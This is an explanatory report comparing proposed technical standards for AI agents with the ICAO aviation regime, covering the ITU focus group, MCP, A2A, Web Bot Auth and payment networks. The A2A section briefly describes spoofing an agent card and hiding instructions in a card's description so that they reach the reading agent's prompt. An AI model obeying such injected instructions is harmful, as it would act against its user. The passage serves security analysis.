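# Harmonizing technical standards for AI agents across states with unequal infrastructure

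## What a standard for AI agents covers and how aviation standards bind states

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf through other software, with limited step-by-step supervision. Standards for AI agents are agreed specifications for how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and behave. Agents routinely work across borders over the internet, between states that may have very different laws, budgets, networks and technical staff. International civil aviation has operated under common standards since the 1940s despite similar differences between states. Nearly every state has accepted those standards, but many apply them only in part.

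An AI agent can act directly on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking website, while a chatbot deals only with its user, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can also work from instructions that leave most of the details open. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents that work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and shop. Definitions still vary enough that the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, compared them in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). A companion post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over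 longer periods. The distinction matters for standards because, in such a team, the agent that contacts a seller may not be the one that took the customer's instructions.

### Identification, communication and behavior

Suppose a user in Nairobi asks an agent to buy a concert ticket from a seller in Lisbon for no more than 80 euros. The agent has to find the seller's service, read the prices, choose a seat, pay, and deliver a valid ticket. A standard could affect this purchase in three ways.

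Identification standards specify how others learn which agent is acting and for whom. The seller in Lisbon wants to know whether its visitor is software, whether it acts for a real customer or a tout with five hundred accounts, and whom to pursue if the payment fails. Chan and colleagues describe a process called identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare this to the way license plates and registries tie cars to drivers. The link need not be public. The seller might learn only that a real person is responsible, while authorized parties could obtain the name if the matter goes to court.

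It is harder to tell what counts as one agent than what counts as one car, since a single AI model may serve millions of users at once. An agent identifier is a code or cryptographic credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session, much as an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other aircraft of that type. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and its deployer, the company that offers it to the public. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that courts cannot assign responsibility for harm until someone has worked out which AI did what.

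An agent's identity is harder to check across borders. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates local identifiers, which distinguish an agent only within one provider's domain, from global identifiers, which work from anywhere on the internet. It also recommends a way to trace the global identifier back to the local one, so that a service in the agent's home domain can confirm that the agent exists there. Someone has to run that service, secure it, and answer queries from abroad at any hour. This is where unequal capacity between states starts to matter. Capacity here means the laws, staff, money, networks and technical tools a state needs to apply a standard and check compliance. Where it is lacking, a foreign seller may be unable to check an agent's credential, which is then worth little to that seller.

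Communication standards specify how the agent discovers that the seller has a service it can use, what format the messages take, and how the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as "reserve this seat at this price". A protocol is an agreed format and sequence of messages that lets two systems work together. Even if the agent and the ticket shop each work well on their own, the sale can fail if one reads the price from a field that the other never sends.

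Behavior standards set out what an agent must do, refuse, log or report. One rule might require the Nairobi agent to ask its user before it spends more than 80 euros. Others might forbid it to buy two hundred tickets under invented names, or require a record of the purchase that an investigator could read a year later. Chan and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would support such rules: oversight layers that let a person step in, rollbacks that undo an action, and channels for reporting incidents. Some requirements fall into more than one category. *Visibility into AI Agents* raises the possibility that a regulator could make agents disclose to people that they are not human. The duty to disclose is a rule of behavior, but software can read the disclosure only if an identification standard covers the signal that carries it.

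The three kinds of standard differ greatly in how much they depend on wide adoption. Chan and colleagues observe that a messaging protocol helps only if both parties can use it and an agent identifier helps only if others can recognize it, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks are useful right away even if hardly anyone else has them. A single state can therefore get some value from adopting a behavior standard alone. It gets very little from identification and communication standards until its neighbors join, so a state without the means to take part limits the others' gains most in those two areas.

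### Voluntary standards, treaty standards and mandates

Trade law defines "standard" narrowly. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) definition, reproduced in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), a standard is a document from a recognized body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods, "with which compliance is not mandatory". Most internet protocols are voluntary standards of this kind. A company that ignores them breaks no law, but others may be unable to connect to its product.

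A mandate is a legal requirement to meet a technical standard by a set date. The text of the standard need not change. A voluntary standard may become a technical regulation once a law requires it, as the Australian foreign ministry explains in *Technical barriers to trade* (DFAT). International trade rules partly push governments to do this. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes an obligation on governments to base their regulations on international standards, with some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it. The paper also traces the friction this mixture has caused in WTO committees, negotiations and disputes. How far the obligation reaches AI agents is doubtful, because the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to products and companies mostly supply agents as an online service.

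A treaty standard is more binding than a voluntary document but less binding than a mandate. States agree by treaty that a common body may adopt standards. Each state then owes the others a duty to apply every adopted standard, move toward it, or at least announce that it will not apply it. This duty falls on governments and binds a company only after its own government has legislated.

AI agents are covered by plenty of voluntary guidance and some binding law, but little in between. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines frameworks from four continents that are relevant to agents, none of which is a treaty standard. They range from the European Union's AI Act, which is binding legislation; to recommendations of the OECD and the G7; to guidance documents from Singapore, New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales.

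Harmonization and interoperability are different, though much writing on AI policy uses the words interchangeably. Harmonization means that different states apply the same rules, while interoperability means that systems work together, whether or not they follow the same rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms for roughly the same idea, simplifying the governance landscape, and then divides interoperability into a technical kind (connected systems) and a regulatory kind (deliberate overlap and consistency between rules). The regulatory kind comes close to what trade lawyers call harmonization. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, for example, defines harmonization as the establishment, recognition and application of common measures by different members.

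The ticket purchase shows why the distinction matters. If Kenya required agents to keep purchase records for five years and Portugal required only one year, the sale would still go through. But if both countries had identical laws requiring every agent to carry an identifier, and their registries issued credentials in incompatible formats, the seller would turn the agent away even though the laws were fully harmonized.

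In practice the two overlap. Electropedia's entry for *harmonized standards* counts standards from different bodies as harmonized if they make products interchangeable or test results mutually intelligible, even if the texts differ in presentation and to some extent in substance. Governments can also keep different rules and accept each other's as equivalent, which the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* encourages. Aviation combines both methods, with a common minimum and mutual recognition above it.

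### How the Chicago Convention works

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, came into force in April 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency that sets standards for international civil aviation. The convention's first article recognizes that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and ICAO has to work within that limit.

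All 193 member states sit in ICAO's Assembly, which elects a Council of 36. The Council adopts Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs, and publishes them as annexes to the Convention. ICAO considers uniform application necessary for a Standard and desirable for a Recommended Practice. The 19 annexes now contain more than 12,000 SARPs, on subjects from pilot licensing to accident investigation. ICAO typically takes about two years to bring a proposal to adoption.

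Under Article 90, the Council adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote. The text then goes to every member state and takes effect unless a majority of them register disapproval, so no government can block it alone. ICAO (2025), in training slides for officials in the Asia-Pacific region, gives the timeline for an amendment to the annex on aerodromes. The Council adopted the amendment on 7 March 2022. States had until 18 July to register disapproval and until 3 October to report whether they would comply, and the amendment applied from 3 November.

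The wording of the Chicago Convention gives states many ways to avoid full compliance. States undertake to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity". They promise airports, radio services and standard communications procedures only so far as they find it practicable. A state that cannot or will not follow a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38. Panama went further when it signed, recording its understanding that the technical annexes were only recommendations that created no binding obligations.

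Other provisions are much more binding. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, the rules made under the Convention apply directly. Article 33 obliges states to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licenses, but only if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. A state that falls below the minimum can no longer insist that others accept its certificates and licenses, which is a serious loss for a country with an international airline. ICAO's Standards seem to get much of their binding force from this conditional recognition, and less from the general duty to cooperate.

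An ICAO Standard binds pilots and airlines only once their state writes it into national law, a step called transposition. ICAO describes interpretation and implementation as a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities. Many small administrations cannot draft thousands of technical rules from scratch, so some borrow existing text. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to the Model Civil Aviation Safety Act* presents a template for this purpose, made up of a model law and a set of regulations that restate ICAO Standards as enforceable requirements, with a blank for the state's name. Copying the text costs much less than employing inspectors to check compliance.

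The duties then divide between states and operators, the airlines and other organizations that fly the aircraft. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. That state issues or validates the aircraft's airworthiness certificate and its crew's licenses, and must take measures to ensure that the aircraft obeys local rules wherever it flies. Each state applies its own rules to every aircraft in its airspace, regardless of nationality. The operator must comply with all the rules that apply along its route, and ICAO holds it responsible for knowing where national procedures differ from international ones. So when a government declares an exception, much of the practical burden falls on foreign airlines. If agent standards worked the same way, it would fall on the companies whose agents do business abroad.

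### Aviation as a test, and four views on agents

Two aviation technologies closely resemble the identification and communication standards that agents need. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its position from satellite signals and broadcasts its position and identity about once a second. Ground stations and nearby aircraft with receivers can track it, even where there is no radar. Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications, or datalink, lets controllers and pilots exchange text messages, such as a clearance to climb, instead of speaking by radio. It works only if the aircraft, the control center and the network between them all support it.

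Aviation is a useful test for three reasons. First, nearly every state takes part, including states with hardly any aircraft of their own. Second, capacity varies enormously among them. Article 5 of the 1944 convention already allowed for this by letting a state prescribe routes or require special permission for flights over regions without adequate navigation facilities. The gap has not closed since. An ICAO secretariat study on economic liberalization discusses many developing states' limited resources for safety and security oversight, and the strain on an essentially national system of supervision as airlines become more multinational. Third, the results are on record because states file their differences with ICAO, ICAO audits their safety oversight, and the dates and costs of technical rollouts are largely public. Few other fields offer eighty years of evidence on what happens when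 rich and poor states sign up to the same technical rules. The comparison is limited because aircraft, unlike AI agents, are few, expensive and easy to see.

There are four competing views on whether common standards for how AI agents identify themselves, communicate and behave can work when states differ greatly in capacity and declare exceptions.

Supporters of an intergovernmental approach want states to adopt one standard through a body like ICAO and let each government declare where it departs from that standard. Supporters of open protocols argue that companies and engineers should write the specifications, because they build the systems and can revise the specifications quickly. NIST favors this approach and calls for "industry-led" standards. Supporters of national systems want each state to register and supervise agents under its own system, then connect it to other states' systems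 later. Supporters of a capacity-first approach argue that states need money, training and infrastructure before they take on obligations. The WTO agreement on food and plant health partly reflects this principle, since it gave its least-developed members a five-year grace period.

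## The case for one intergovernmental standard with declared exceptions

The simplest argument for a common standard is that it requires far fewer agreements. If each of ICAO's 193 members had to agree with every other member on whose agent identifiers to accept, they would need 18,528 bilateral agreements. With a common standard, each state joins once. Small administrations gain the most, since they have few officials to spare for negotiations and tend to end up with whatever terms a larger partner offers.

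A common standard could also settle which government has to act when an agent does harm. Suppose the agent from Nairobi buys two hundred concert tickets under invented names. The seller in Lisbon needs records that only the agent's deployer holds, and a Portuguese court may be unable to make a foreign company hand them over, though the company's own government usually can. If that government had promised by treaty to take responsibility for agents under its jurisdiction, Portugal could turn to it, and deployers would gain less by moving to wherever supervision is weakest.

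Declared exceptions are for states that cannot meet the full standard. A country might be able to issue identifiers but have nobody to answer foreign queries outside office hours. If it stays out of the system, sellers abroad have little reason to accept its agents. If it joins and hides the gap, they rely on a check that nobody performs at night. If it declares the gap, a seller in Lisbon can hold a ticket until morning or ask for a deposit, and the country keeps its vote on the next version of the standard. This depends on governments filing these declarations and keeping them current.

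The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, makes a similar diagnosis in its terms of reference for a new expert group on agents. It blames fragmented identity systems for inconsistent decisions about whom to trust, and warns that across borders "trust cannot be established or enforced by a single authority". The ICAO model does not need a single enforcer, because ICAO writes the common rules and leaves enforcement to its members. It therefore avoids the objection that opponents of intergovernmental standards could draw from ITU's warning.

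### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this division of labor to AI in general. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. The proposal is modeled on three existing bodies: ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (which does similar work for shipping), and the Financial Action Task Force (which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short). National regulators would still license and inspect companies, while the new organization would examine the regulators.

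In a shorter post, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, three of the researchers, Trager, Kreps and Harack, write that a few major states could found the organization before any worldwide agreement exists. The founders would agree on minimum standards and on a procedure for deciding whether a state's regulatory regime meets them. A state could fail because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

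Trade restrictions would put pressure on states to join. To be certified, a state would have to commit to banning imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The standards could also require it to ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to those jurisdictions. Each new member would therefore make it more expensive for other states to stay out. This goes further than aviation, where each government decides for itself whether to restrict airlines from a state with poor oversight.

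Certification fits awkwardly with declared exceptions. An ICAO member can notify a difference and remain a member, but a state must meet a minimum standard to be certified. Admitting that it cannot enforce a rule gives certifiers a reason to refuse it, so it has a motive to keep quiet. To get both certification and honest declarations, the founders would need to split their rules into a short core that every certified state must meet and a longer list from which states may depart by notice. For agents, the core might include a working way to check identifiers, while the length of time companies keep purchase records could safely go on the longer list. Most of the hard bargaining would be over what belongs in the core.

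The enforcement test would also be hardest on poor states that have copied a model law but cannot pay inspectors. Under the proposal, such a state could lose export markets and access to the chips it might need to build its own technical capacity. Trager and his co-authors hope to balance limits on harmful proliferation against the spread of AI's benefits, and to give affected communities around the world a voice. But if a few major powers wrote the first standards, most governments would receive them already written and face trade penalties for failing to comply.

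An import ban would be hard to apply to goods. A customs officer inspecting a container of shoes cannot tell whether an AI system in an uncertified country planned the production run. WTO members must also, with some exceptions, treat each other's goods alike, so a ban would invite legal challenges. With agents, there may be no goods to stop. The nearest equivalent would be for sellers' software to automatically refuse credentials from uncertified jurisdictions at every purchase. That would be easier to enforce than a customs ban, although it would not catch an agent that hides its credential and poses as a human customer.

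Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). A body that certifies governments would be a much bigger step than a panel that assesses evidence. American opposition would harm such a body beyond the loss of one vote, because a ban on chip exports would have little effect without the country whose companies design most advanced chips.

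### What the ITU has started

No organization of the kind Trager and colleagues described exists. The closest effort under way for agents is the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), which ITU (2026) announced on 9 July at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The ITU usually gathers experts in a focus group before it writes a formal standard. Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, wrote that the ITU had chosen a focus group "rather than a rulebook".

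The group reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's committee for security standards. Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, quotes the committee's chair, Arnaud Taddei, on "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right". The planned outputs include common definitions, reference architectures that show how agents could find and identify one another, criteria for assessing agents continuously, and a roadmap for later standards.

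In the terms of reference, ITU wants the group to study how to establish, keep checking and withdraw trust in an agent. Suggested projects include analyzing what a proof of delegation (evidence that a user authorized an agent) should contain and studying how agents could identify themselves when they make payments. Another project would survey which devices people own in selected areas of the least developed countries and recommend security levels those devices can achieve. That would give the group some evidence on unequal infrastructure before anyone sets technical requirements.

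The group's terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance, and digital ID and its content, the last because the ITU regards it as a national matter. For the ticket sale, the group could recommend how the agent from Nairobi proves whom it acts for. It could not specify the messages the agent uses to reserve a seat or tell Kenya or Portugal how to govern agents.

The terms of reference list ICAO among several operational frameworks for the group to review. The others are AAMVA, Austroads and EReg, associations of road and vehicle authorities that deal with matters such as driver's licenses. Their inclusion suggests that the drafters had in mind ICAO's passport specifications, not its safety regime. Passports are an encouraging precedent for identifiers because states issue them under their own laws, yet border posts around the world can read them.

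Governments own the process, but people from companies lead it. The ITU lists two co-chairs, Debora Comparin of Thales and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, and two vice-chairs, from Huawei and the US firm Knostic. Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free, and delegates can take part remotely, which helps states that could not pay for travel. The group works only in English. In late November, the ITU's page on the group still listed its working groups as "Coming soon".

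The ITU scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, and the second for 26 and 27 January 2027 in Geneva. No results from the Paris meeting seem to have become public in the first days of December.

Study Group 17 has meanwhile begun drafting its own standards. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a statement addressed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, lists 25 work items on agents as of June 2026, 17 of them new. The items range from a common data model for agent identity to security guidance for public health services that use agents. The committee approved none of them at its June meeting. It advanced a single text, on security requirements for AI systems in general, to consultation with ITU member states. It also asked the IETF to map its own projects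 against the list, acknowledging that much of the relevant engineering happens elsewhere.

The ITU's highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 and could have given this work a stronger political basis. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. Governments made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority, along with technical expertise in developing countries. No decision specific to agents has become public, and the ITU restricts access to the provisional Final Acts.

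Before the conference, governments disagreed about how much the ITU should do on AI. The United States proposed amending the AI resolution adopted at the previous conference, in 2022, to prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* in CircleID. Rutkowski calls the five other proposals on the resolution modest. They came from African, Arab and European groupings, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. The outcome is not public either. If the American text prevailed, the ITU could probably still write technical specifications for agent identity, but it would have little room to monitor what governments do with them.

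### From a voluntary Recommendation to a treaty duty

The focus group's documents are far from equivalent to an ICAO Standard. ITU notes on the group's page that these technical reports and specifications are not ITU-T Recommendations, the standards that ITU's standardization arm issues. Study Group 17 would first have to turn them into Recommendations and get those approved. Even then, Recommendations are voluntary, and a state that ignores one does not have to explain why.

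A voluntary standard can still be widely used. Browsers verify websites using digital certificates that follow X.509, an ITU-T Recommendation that the focus group may study how to adapt to agents. X.509 spread because browsers, websites and certificate issuers all needed a shared format. But no register lists which governments apply it in full, and a state that cannot run a reliable certificate service has no duty to warn anyone.

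The ITU has binding treaties, including the International Telecommunication Regulations. Under the 1988 version, a Recommendation does not gain the treaty's legal force just because the treaty mentions it. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations on these regulations in 2026, and others wanted to end the review. CircleID reports that the Internet Society, a nonprofit that defends the present division of labor in running the internet, opposed new talks because of the split over internet provisions at the 2012 treaty conference. A treaty chapter on AI agents would run into the same dispute.

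The table compares the ICAO regime with the position of agents at the ITU.

| Element | Aviation under ICAO | AI agents at the ITU in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The Council adopts a Standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless most states disapprove | Study Group 17 is drafting voluntary Recommendations |
| Duty on states | Apply the Standard or notify a difference | Neither duty exists |
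| Responsible state | Chiefly the state that registers the aircraft, with duties also for the state it flies over | No agreed rule |
| Recognition | States must accept certificates and licenses that meet the minimum | Each state or company decides which credentials to accept |
| Oversight | ICAO audits each state's safety oversight | No one audits states |

To close these gaps, states would need a new or amended treaty, a public register of exceptions with filing deadlines, and a secretariat with enough staff to audit national authorities. The hardest part may be deciding which state is responsible for an agent. Suppose a user in Kenya hires an agent from an Irish deployer, which runs an American model on servers in Singapore. If the user's state were responsible, Kenya would be vouching for software its officials had never examined. If the developer's state were responsible, the United States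 and China would have to answer for a large share of the world's agents, and Kenya's capacity would matter much less. Making the deployer's state responsible avoids both problems but encourages companies to incorporate where oversight is lax, as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience. The choice would determine which states need inspectors, and therefore how much unequal capacity harms the system.

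States could build part of this without a treaty. A group of them could name the Recommendations they intend to apply, publish their departures in a common format, and accept agent credentials from members that do both. The focus group's planned work on machine-readable trust policies would help. A ticket seller's software could read a declared exception during the purchase and request a deposit before releasing the ticket, whereas an airline has to find out for itself where national procedures differ along its route.

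## The case for open protocols set by companies and engineers

Supporters of open protocols doubt that standards for agents need to wait for a treaty. Anyone can read and implement an open protocol without paying for a license. In this view, internet standards spread because they were useful and free, and they reached poor countries inside software that people there already wanted to run. A ticket shop in Nairobi could encrypt its payment page without Kenya's government signing anything. Agent protocols could spread the same way.

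Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, makes this case in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar argues that online shopping took off only after encryption and the browser's padlock icon gave customers a reason to trust unfamiliar sites with their card numbers. No retailer could solve that problem alone, so the industry adopted a shared standard. A more recent example is the passkey, a cryptographic login that replaces passwords and now covers billions of accounts. The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys, so Shikiar has a stake in the comparison, but they did spread without a treaty.

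Shikiar sets three requirements for purchases by agents. Each agent needs durable cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. Each transaction needs limits set by the user. Every action must trace back to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. OAuth, a widely used protocol, already does something similar. It allows a user to let one app see a calendar held by another without sharing the password, and to cancel that permission later.

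The US government backs this approach through NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative promotes industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, supports open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain, and advances research on agent security and identity. NIST began by asking for comments on agent security, due on 9 March 2026, and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization, due on 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. The government gathers evidence and publishes guidelines, while companies and open-source communities write the protocols.

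### Connecting agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs it. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The protocol mainly saves developers from writing the same connector many times. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty services would take 500 custom connectors. With a common protocol, each application and service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

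To sell tickets this way, the seller in Lisbon would run an MCP server, a program that offers its tools to agents. The agent from Nairobi first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. A tool for reserving seats might need an event, a seat number and a maximum price. The AI model chooses the tool and fills in the values, the agent's software sends the call, and the server runs it and returns the result. The server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol's maintainers call these labels hints, because the seller writes them and an agent cannot tell from the label alone whether it is true.

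The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the project's blog listed no later specification in late November. This version made the protocol's core stateless, so a server can answer each request without a record of earlier ones. Large services benefit most, because any of their machines can handle the next request. Agents can also store and reuse the list of tools, which should slightly help users on slow or expensive connections.

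A release note from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes a formal process for extensions, which are optional features outside the core. Each extension has its own identifier and version number, and client and server each list the ones they support. Two programs with different extensions can still work together using the core. The maintainers can change which features belong to the core by publishing a new version, without negotiating a treaty.

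Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers is much smaller. The total also doesn't show how many developers work in poor countries.

### Connecting agents to other agents

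Agents use MCP to work with tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to delegate work to other agents, whose model, memory and plans they cannot see. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that A2A had moved under the same governing body as MCP on 17 August 2026.

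*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains the exchange. A company publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's name and skills, the addresses and message formats others can use to reach it, and how they must authenticate. The Nairobi agent fetches the card of the seller's agent, picks the first listed connection it supports, and sends a message asking for a seat.

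The seller's agent then usually opens a task with its own identifier and reports whether the task is in progress, waiting for input, completed, failed or rejected. If it needs approval before charging 80 euros, it can pause the task and ask for authorization. An agent working for another agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The pause does not count as permission. When the task is complete, the seller's agent returns the ticket.

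Some of these design choices suit poor connections. The Nairobi agent can keep a connection open while it waits, receive a notification at a web address, or check the task's status periodically. Checking works even from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic. Since version 1.0, an agent that has lost track of its tasks can request a list of them. If the network fails halfway through a purchase, the agent can reconnect and find out whether the sale went through before it tries to buy a second ticket.

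The agent card has a simple form of declared exception. For example, a card must show whether the agent supports notifications. If the agent doesn't support them and another agent requests them, the protocol requires a specific error in reply, so the other agent can immediately choose a different method. These declarations cover only what one company's software can do, not whether any government supervises the company.

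In the second part of the guide, Ghumare points out that A2A also has no standard registry where agents can find one another, and no agreed meaning for the skills on a card. Two companies might both list "ticket sales", for example, when only one of them includes resale at any price. Attackers can also copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in a card's description that end up in the prompt of the agent reading it. A company can sign its card cryptographically, which reveals any later change, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the company that holds the key.

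### How a website checks a signed request

Many agents will use websites built for people, which offer neither an MCP server nor an agent card. Today these sites identify automated visitors mostly by the name the visitor's software gives, which anyone can copy, or by network address. Getting a dedicated block of addresses takes money and specialist knowledge, so this system favors large companies.

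The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025 to replace these methods with cryptographic ones. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers AI agents acting for users as well as search crawlers and web archives. It excludes connections between agents, the identity of the end user, and reputation systems for agents.

The main specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still a draft. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google. The group adopted this version on 1 September 2026, after the April deadline its charter had set for finished specifications.

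Suppose the company that deploys the Nairobi agent has its own web domain. A signed visit to the seller's site would go as follows:

1. The company creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its domain.
2. Before the agent requests the page for a seat, its software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the seller's domain name and the address of the company's directory.
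3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines of data. They contain the signature itself, a description of it (the parts of the request it covers, its creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key), and the directory's address.
4. The seller's server fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy. It picks the public key that matches the fingerprint and checks the signature. The check fails if someone without the private key made the signature, or if anyone has changed a part of the request that it covers.
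5. The seller decides what to do. It might admit the agent, limit it to two tickets or block it, and it can record the directory's address for next time.

The seller learns from a valid signature that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Because the directory sits at a fixed place on the domain, the seller also learns that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key. The seller can recognize the same party on later visits, even after the company has replaced its keys.

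The seller does not learn who runs the company, whether the agent is honest, who the user is, or whether that user authorized the purchase. If the payment fails, the seller has a domain name to start from, but it may need the domain's registration records, a business register or a court order to find a person or company it can sue.

The minimum signature also protects less than a buyer might expect. It ties the request to the seller's site, but not to a particular page or order. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a signed request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The company can prevent this reuse by making the signature cover the page address and a digest of the order, a short code that changes if the order does. The company clearly should do this for purchases, but the draft leaves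 it optional.

A stolen key causes a similar problem, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The company can delete the public key from its directory, but sellers who hold a copy may keep accepting the thief's signatures until that copy expires. In the draft's sample directory, a copy lasts one day.

For states with little capacity, the main attraction of this design is that it requires little of them. The home-domain service that *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* recommended would have to answer queries day and night, whereas Web Bot Auth needs only a small file, which a company in Nairobi could place with an inexpensive web host. The seller and the company need no earlier relationship, and no ministry has to be involved. Meunier and Major also tell websites not to discard stored keys just because a directory is unreachable, so a power cut in one country does not cancel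 a company's keys everywhere. However, a seller without a stored copy cannot attribute the agent's request to the company until the directory is back online.

### Whether rivals can connect their protocols

Leaving protocols to companies could produce several incompatible ones. Payments are a good test of this because three large competitors have each released an agent protocol: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, and the Agentic Mobile Protocol from Ant International, a payment company that separated from China's Ant Group.

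On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced joint work on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, a name that echoes banks' know-your-customer checks. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three goals: to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, to agree on shared security and behavior requirements for certifying agents, and to monitor agents' transactions continuously. Each network would keep its own process for verifying agents and deciding on payments.

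*Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, in The Next Web, reports an Ant executive's example of an agent that registered with Ant and would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard. This resembles the recognition of pilot licenses in aviation, but the payment networks have not accepted any duty to recognize each other's approvals, so any of them could still reject an agent.

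The project could matter a great deal in countries where many people pay by phone and few have a credit card. Ant built its protocol for digital wallets instead of cards, and it says that linking an agent to a wallet takes half as many steps as linking it to a card, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*. Ant's Alipay+ service connects more than 50 wallets and banking apps, which together have 2 billion user accounts. If the three companies succeed, an agent approved for one of those wallets might be able to pay at shops that accept only cards.

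So far this is weak evidence that private companies can connect rival formats. In September the companies agreed only to explore common principles, and their joint work covers payments in Singapore. In November two of the three announced progress on verifying an agent's identity and authorization in consumer purchases and business payments (Thailand Business News, *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific*, 2026). The companies are also working through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and building on a framework for financial agents that the bank was already involved in. Few poor countries have a regulator that could bring three global payment companies together.

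A2A is a better example. In August 2025, IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A, apparently without any government's involvement. A2A was only four months old, so neither side had many users to move. Payment networks with millions of merchants will find it harder to give up their own formats.

The number of organizations involved may be less of a problem than it seems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication than expected between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another body that writes web standards. MCP, A2A and Web Bot Auth also cover different connections. However, a company that sells through all of them still has to keep up with changes to each one.

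### A few companies write the rules

The first objection is that these protocols come mostly from American companies. Six of the A2A project's seven founding organizations are American (Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow), and the seventh, SAP, is German. MCP and the main Web Bot Auth draft each began at an American company. NIST writes of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" in the same notice where it promises to spread the benefits of agents across the world. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether the protocols will stay open if American interests change.

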